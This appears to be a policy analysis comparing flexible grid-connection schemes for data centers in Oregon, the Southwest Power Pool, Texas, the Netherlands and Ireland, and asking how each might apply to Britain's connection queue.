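Portland General Electric (PGE) supplies Hillsboro, where new data centers want between 50 and 500 MW each. Its transmission network there is close to its limit, but the highest demand peaks last only a few hours on five to ten days a year (St. John, *Oregon utility tries out a faster, cheaper way to power data centers*). PGE offered to put data centers that agreed to be flexible "at the top of the queue" for more power, while those that wanted full power at all times would have to wait for new lines.

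In October 2025, Portland General Electric (PGE), a utility in Oregon, said that planning software from the startup GridCARE had helped it find more than 80 MW of grid capacity for data centers to use in 2026. PGE expected to connect several customers years earlier than it first thought, Utility Dive reported. It hopes to connect 400 MW of data center expansions in Hillsboro by 2029, but calls flexibility "just a bridging strategy" until it can build more.

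In the first project to become public, Aligned Data Centers (2025) and the energy company Calibrant signed an agreement for a battery that can supply 31 MW for two hours. At full output, the battery would offset 43% of the 72 MW site's demand, slightly more than the deepest cut in London. Over a four-hour peak, it could supply only about 15 MW on average.

PGE will call on the battery at critical times through its existing program for standby generators. Aligned will pay for the battery, and Calibrant will build and run it. The battery connects on the grid's side of the meter, so Aligned's computers can run at full speed while it discharges. These details come from Energy-Storage.news' *Turning data centres from a ‘potential liability to a grid asset’*. The project therefore tests whether a utility will connect a customer sooner in return for power it can control, but not whether a data center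 will accept less computing.

The data center was already built and potentially faced a wait of several years for power. PGE delivered the first power before Calibrant had built the battery, so the battery can't have supplied the missing capacity. PGE may have agreed to connect the site because it knew the battery was coming, but a better test of the battery's effect is whether the site reaches full power early. Macquarie's *Accelerating data centre interconnection in power constrained, high-risk grid markets* says the battery is planned to start in the second half of 2026, and the companies don't appear to have announced that it is running. Macquarie's asset management arm has both Aligned and Calibrant in its portfolio, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

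Oregon's regulator has since declined to create standard terms for flexible data centers. The data center company Verrus wanted a separate rate for sites that could cut at least 20 MW or 25% of their peak demand, whichever was larger. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) found that the value of flexibility depended too much on the location and the customer for a single approach. The commission will consider credits in individual contracts instead. By contrast, Ofgem rejected a flexibility test for the British queue because it wanted checks that didn't require case-by-case judgment.

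PGE's Isaac Barrow told Construction Dive (2026) that traditional bill credits were too small to guarantee that AI data centers would slow profitable work when asked. He thinks an earlier connection would be a stronger incentive, provided that PGE can monitor the site's demand and control it when necessary.

### Up to seven years of non-firm power

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid across a large part of the central United States. On 5 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved SPP's new non-firm service for large loads, called CHILLS. A customer can use spare transmission capacity for up to seven years while it waits for firm service, according to Utility Dive.

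This is close to what National Grid and its partners want for British data centers. In the earlier example, the substation would be ready in 2029 and the wider reinforcement in 2033, so seven years would more than cover the gap.

Southwest Power Pool (SPP) offers its non-firm service to loads of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kilovolts, or at least 10 MW at lower voltages. SPP can cut these customers' power when its network is constrained or in an emergency, and firm customers have priority over them. Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service* lists these terms but doesn't mention any annual limit on the cuts or payment for them. Customers that haven't secured firm service by the end of the non-firm period can't stay on non-firm service indefinitely.

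SPP warns that customers could lose power entirely in extreme circumstances, and says that generation at the site would make this less likely. In those circumstances, as with a fully non-firm connection in Britain, a 40% cut in computing wouldn't be enough, and a lender would have no maximum loss to plan for.

SPP asked for the service to start on 1 July 2026, so it has been available for about five months at most. That is too short a time to tell whether data centers will accept the terms or open early because of them.

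FERC wants other grid operators to consider similar services. In a June order to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, FERC (2026) cited concerns that large loads were not joining the transmission system efficiently. According to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC acts on large load integration*, regional operators must consider services for flexible customers, including non-firm access while upgrades are being built. The National Law Review reports that PJM must also create interim non-firm service for customers that share a site with a power plant and can limit how much they draw from the grid.

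### Full disconnection in Texas

In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, a law on large electricity users. Some of its strictest terms apply to new data centers of at least 75 MW that share a grid connection with an existing power station. The data center can use the station's output directly, but it must stop drawing power within 30 minutes if ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, orders it to in an emergency. It receives no compensation and can't sell flexibility services to ERCOT.

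In July 2026, the state regulator applied these rules to a 260 MW AI data center that the developer Crusoe planned with Google at a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County. In April, the regulator had required a neighboring 265 MW data center to be able to disconnect within 30 minutes in an emergency. The companies argued that ERCOT shouldn't be able to cut power to both data centers, because together they would use about twice as much power as the wind farm could generate.

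The regulator disagreed because, if only one data center disconnected, the other could use all the wind power and leave none for the grid. It required the second data center to disconnect as well, bringing the total obligation to 525.5 MW, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). The regulator agreed that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

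Texas requires the 260 MW data center to be able to cut its draw to zero within 30 minutes. That is ample time for software like Conductor to respond, but a 40% cut would still leave the data center drawing 156 MW. Crusoe argued that shutting down within 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The regulator treated this as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection.

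The decision approves a proposed data center but doesn't prove that it will open sooner. The regulator must also review the conditions after three to five years, with no guarantee that it will ease them.

Senate Bill 6 also requires ERCOT to create a separate service for managing large users' demand. The service must give them at least 24 hours' notice, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 positions Texas to better manage large electrical loads*. That would make it much easier to reschedule computing, but data centers under the shared-connection rules can't take part in the service.

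Another option under ERCOT's new connection process would put a firm cap on how much a site draws from the grid, and the site could meet the rest of its demand with its own generation. In August, however, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers in the queue, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of the process. Keel Infrastructure's *Digital Power Digest* (2026) gives 10 December as the target date for the audit.

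### Dutch contracts that suit batteries

The Netherlands limits how many hours a year the operator can cut a customer's power, which is what many British developers want. TenneT Netherlands, which runs the Dutch high-voltage network, introduced "time-dependent transmission rights" in March 2025 (TenneT Netherlands, 2026). Customers can use the network for at least 85% of the hours in a year, and TenneT can partly or fully restrict their use in the rest.

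TenneT estimated that up to 9.1 GW of capacity was available outside peak hours, while more than 70 GW of customers were waiting for a connection. Most of the new capacity was due to go to batteries, according to ESS News' *6 GW of Dutch batteries about to get grid access* (2025). Power Technology reported that TenneT had allocated 2.3 GW by the time it announced the estimate and would distribute the rest mainly first-come, first-served, while taking social priorities into account.

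ESS News' *Battery developers race for Dutch grid access as TenneT unlocks 9 GW* (2025) describes signed contracts for batteries of 300 MW and 350 MW, each able to run for four hours at full power. Battery operators can wait until the network is less busy and still recharge in a few hours, while data center operators want their sites to run all the time.

The 15% of the year during which TenneT may cut power is 1,314 hours. In the earlier example of a site with 40 MW of non-firm power, losing all 40 MW for that long would cost about $158 million a year, more than the $105 million annual profit that the 40 MW would earn without cuts. TenneT might use only some of its permitted hours, but a lender would have to consider all of them. The Dutch terms would be more attractive if the data center could cover many of those hours with a battery or generator.

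Dutch operators are still developing these contracts. The regulator, ACM, approved the underlying rules in 2024, and the operators have since proposed letting customers combine time-dependent rights with fully variable rights outside congested areas, according to their joint proposal, *Voorstel codewijziging volledig variabel transportrecht*. ACM's *Publiekssamenvatting verbeteropdracht TenneT* schedules work from 2026 to 2029 on common policies, data and computer systems for alternative transmission rights. Britain would probably also need time to put new contracts into practice after Ofgem approved them.

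### Ireland asks data centers to bring power

In 2021, Ireland's regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer connections only to data centers that fitted the needs of the electricity system. The criteria were so strict that they amounted to a moratorium, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

In February 2025, the CRU proposed replacing mandatory curtailment with a requirement to provide generation or storage (Matheson, *Proposed Decision on Data Centre Connections*, 2025). The CRU also considered giving grid operators discretionary powers over data centers' demand. Ofgem, by contrast, is now considering a mandatory curtailment backstop.

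Ireland's final connection policy for large energy users followed on 12 December 2025. A data center above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 MW, has to provide new generation, on site or nearby, that the grid operator can call on. It also has to support enough new renewable generation to cover at least 80% of its annual demand, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). Grid operators will consider whether the data center's location is already short of capacity.

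A 100 MW data center running at full power all year would need about 700 GWh of new renewable electricity a year. That would take about 270 MW of wind turbines producing an average of 30% of their maximum output. The data center has six years to meet this requirement, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*.

The generation or storage must also supply the wholesale market, so the data center can earn money from it. But the policy gives no obvious credit for slowing the data center's computing, and a company that has to build a power station may not open its data center any sooner.

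### Forecasts and announcements

The largest claimed time savings come from modeling. *Flexible Data Centers* (2025) estimates that a 500 MW data center could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual, if it accepted a flexible connection and provided its own power capacity.

Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC’s data center fast lane* reports that sites in a modeling study needed backup power for only 40 to 70 hours a year. One site could earn an extra $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion by connecting three years earlier. This supports the earlier calculation that waiting usually costs far more than a limited number of cuts. The study doesn't show that a grid operator would accept the terms or that the equipment would arrive on time.

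In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it and Emerald AI were working with six energy companies on data centers that could connect to the grid faster. The announcement includes no signed connection agreements or demand figures. The companies "intend to identify and advance project opportunities", many of which would use on-site generators and batteries.

Utilities and data centers also disagree over who should control a cut. Silicon Valley Power, which is preparing the Santa Clara pilot with NVIDIA, insists on being able to disconnect a data center itself in return for a faster and larger connection. EPRI's Anuja Ratnayake told Construction Dive that data centers find this hard to accept because a sudden loss of power could damage expensive equipment. Software could reduce the data center's power use first, with the utility's switch as a backup, but the two sides would have to agree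 on when the utility could use it.

### How much of this applies to Britain?

PGE plans its own network, runs power stations and sells electricity to customers, so it can compare the cost of a battery, a new line and a new power station, then offer a flexible data center an earlier connection. NGET doesn't control the British queue, so even if it found room for a flexible site, it might be unable to promise it a place ahead of others.

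The SPP service also solves a problem for customers without enough generation to serve their demand, who normally can't get transmission service from SPP. British data centers don't face this problem in the same form because they can buy electricity from a supplier without first securing a particular power station.

The amount of spare capacity outside peak hours matters even more. If PGE's busiest periods lasted four hours on ten days a year, a data center that had to give up 40 MW during those periods would lose about $4.8 million of computing, on the same assumptions as the Dutch example. The Dutch limit would allow a loss more than 30 times as large. A British developer can't tell which case its contract would resemble without an estimate of how many hours a year it would have to cut its power use at a given substation or transmission boundary.

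Oregon also charges data centers more directly for the network they require. Under the regulator's May order, a large data center must pay the full cost of expanding the local network. It must also pay for at least 90% of its contracted transmission and generation capacity, even if it uses less. Contracts must last at least ten years. Sites of 100 MW or more also pay an extra cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $8.8 million a year for a 100 MW site running at full power.

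These charges reduce the risk that other customers will pay for equipment a data center doesn't use, and give developers a reason to request less capacity or reduce their effect on the grid. Texas has considered similar protections in a draft rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026). New demand customers on Britain's local networks usually pay nothing toward reinforcement, so most of their incentive to be flexible has to come from an earlier connection.

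The foreign examples are also better evidence for batteries and generators than for software. Aligned is relying on a battery, Ireland requires generation or storage, and Texas requires a complete disconnection that computing flexibility alone can't provide. British planners could copy the Hillsboro arrangement without waiting for more trials of Conductor, although a two-hour battery would do little in a long winter shortage.
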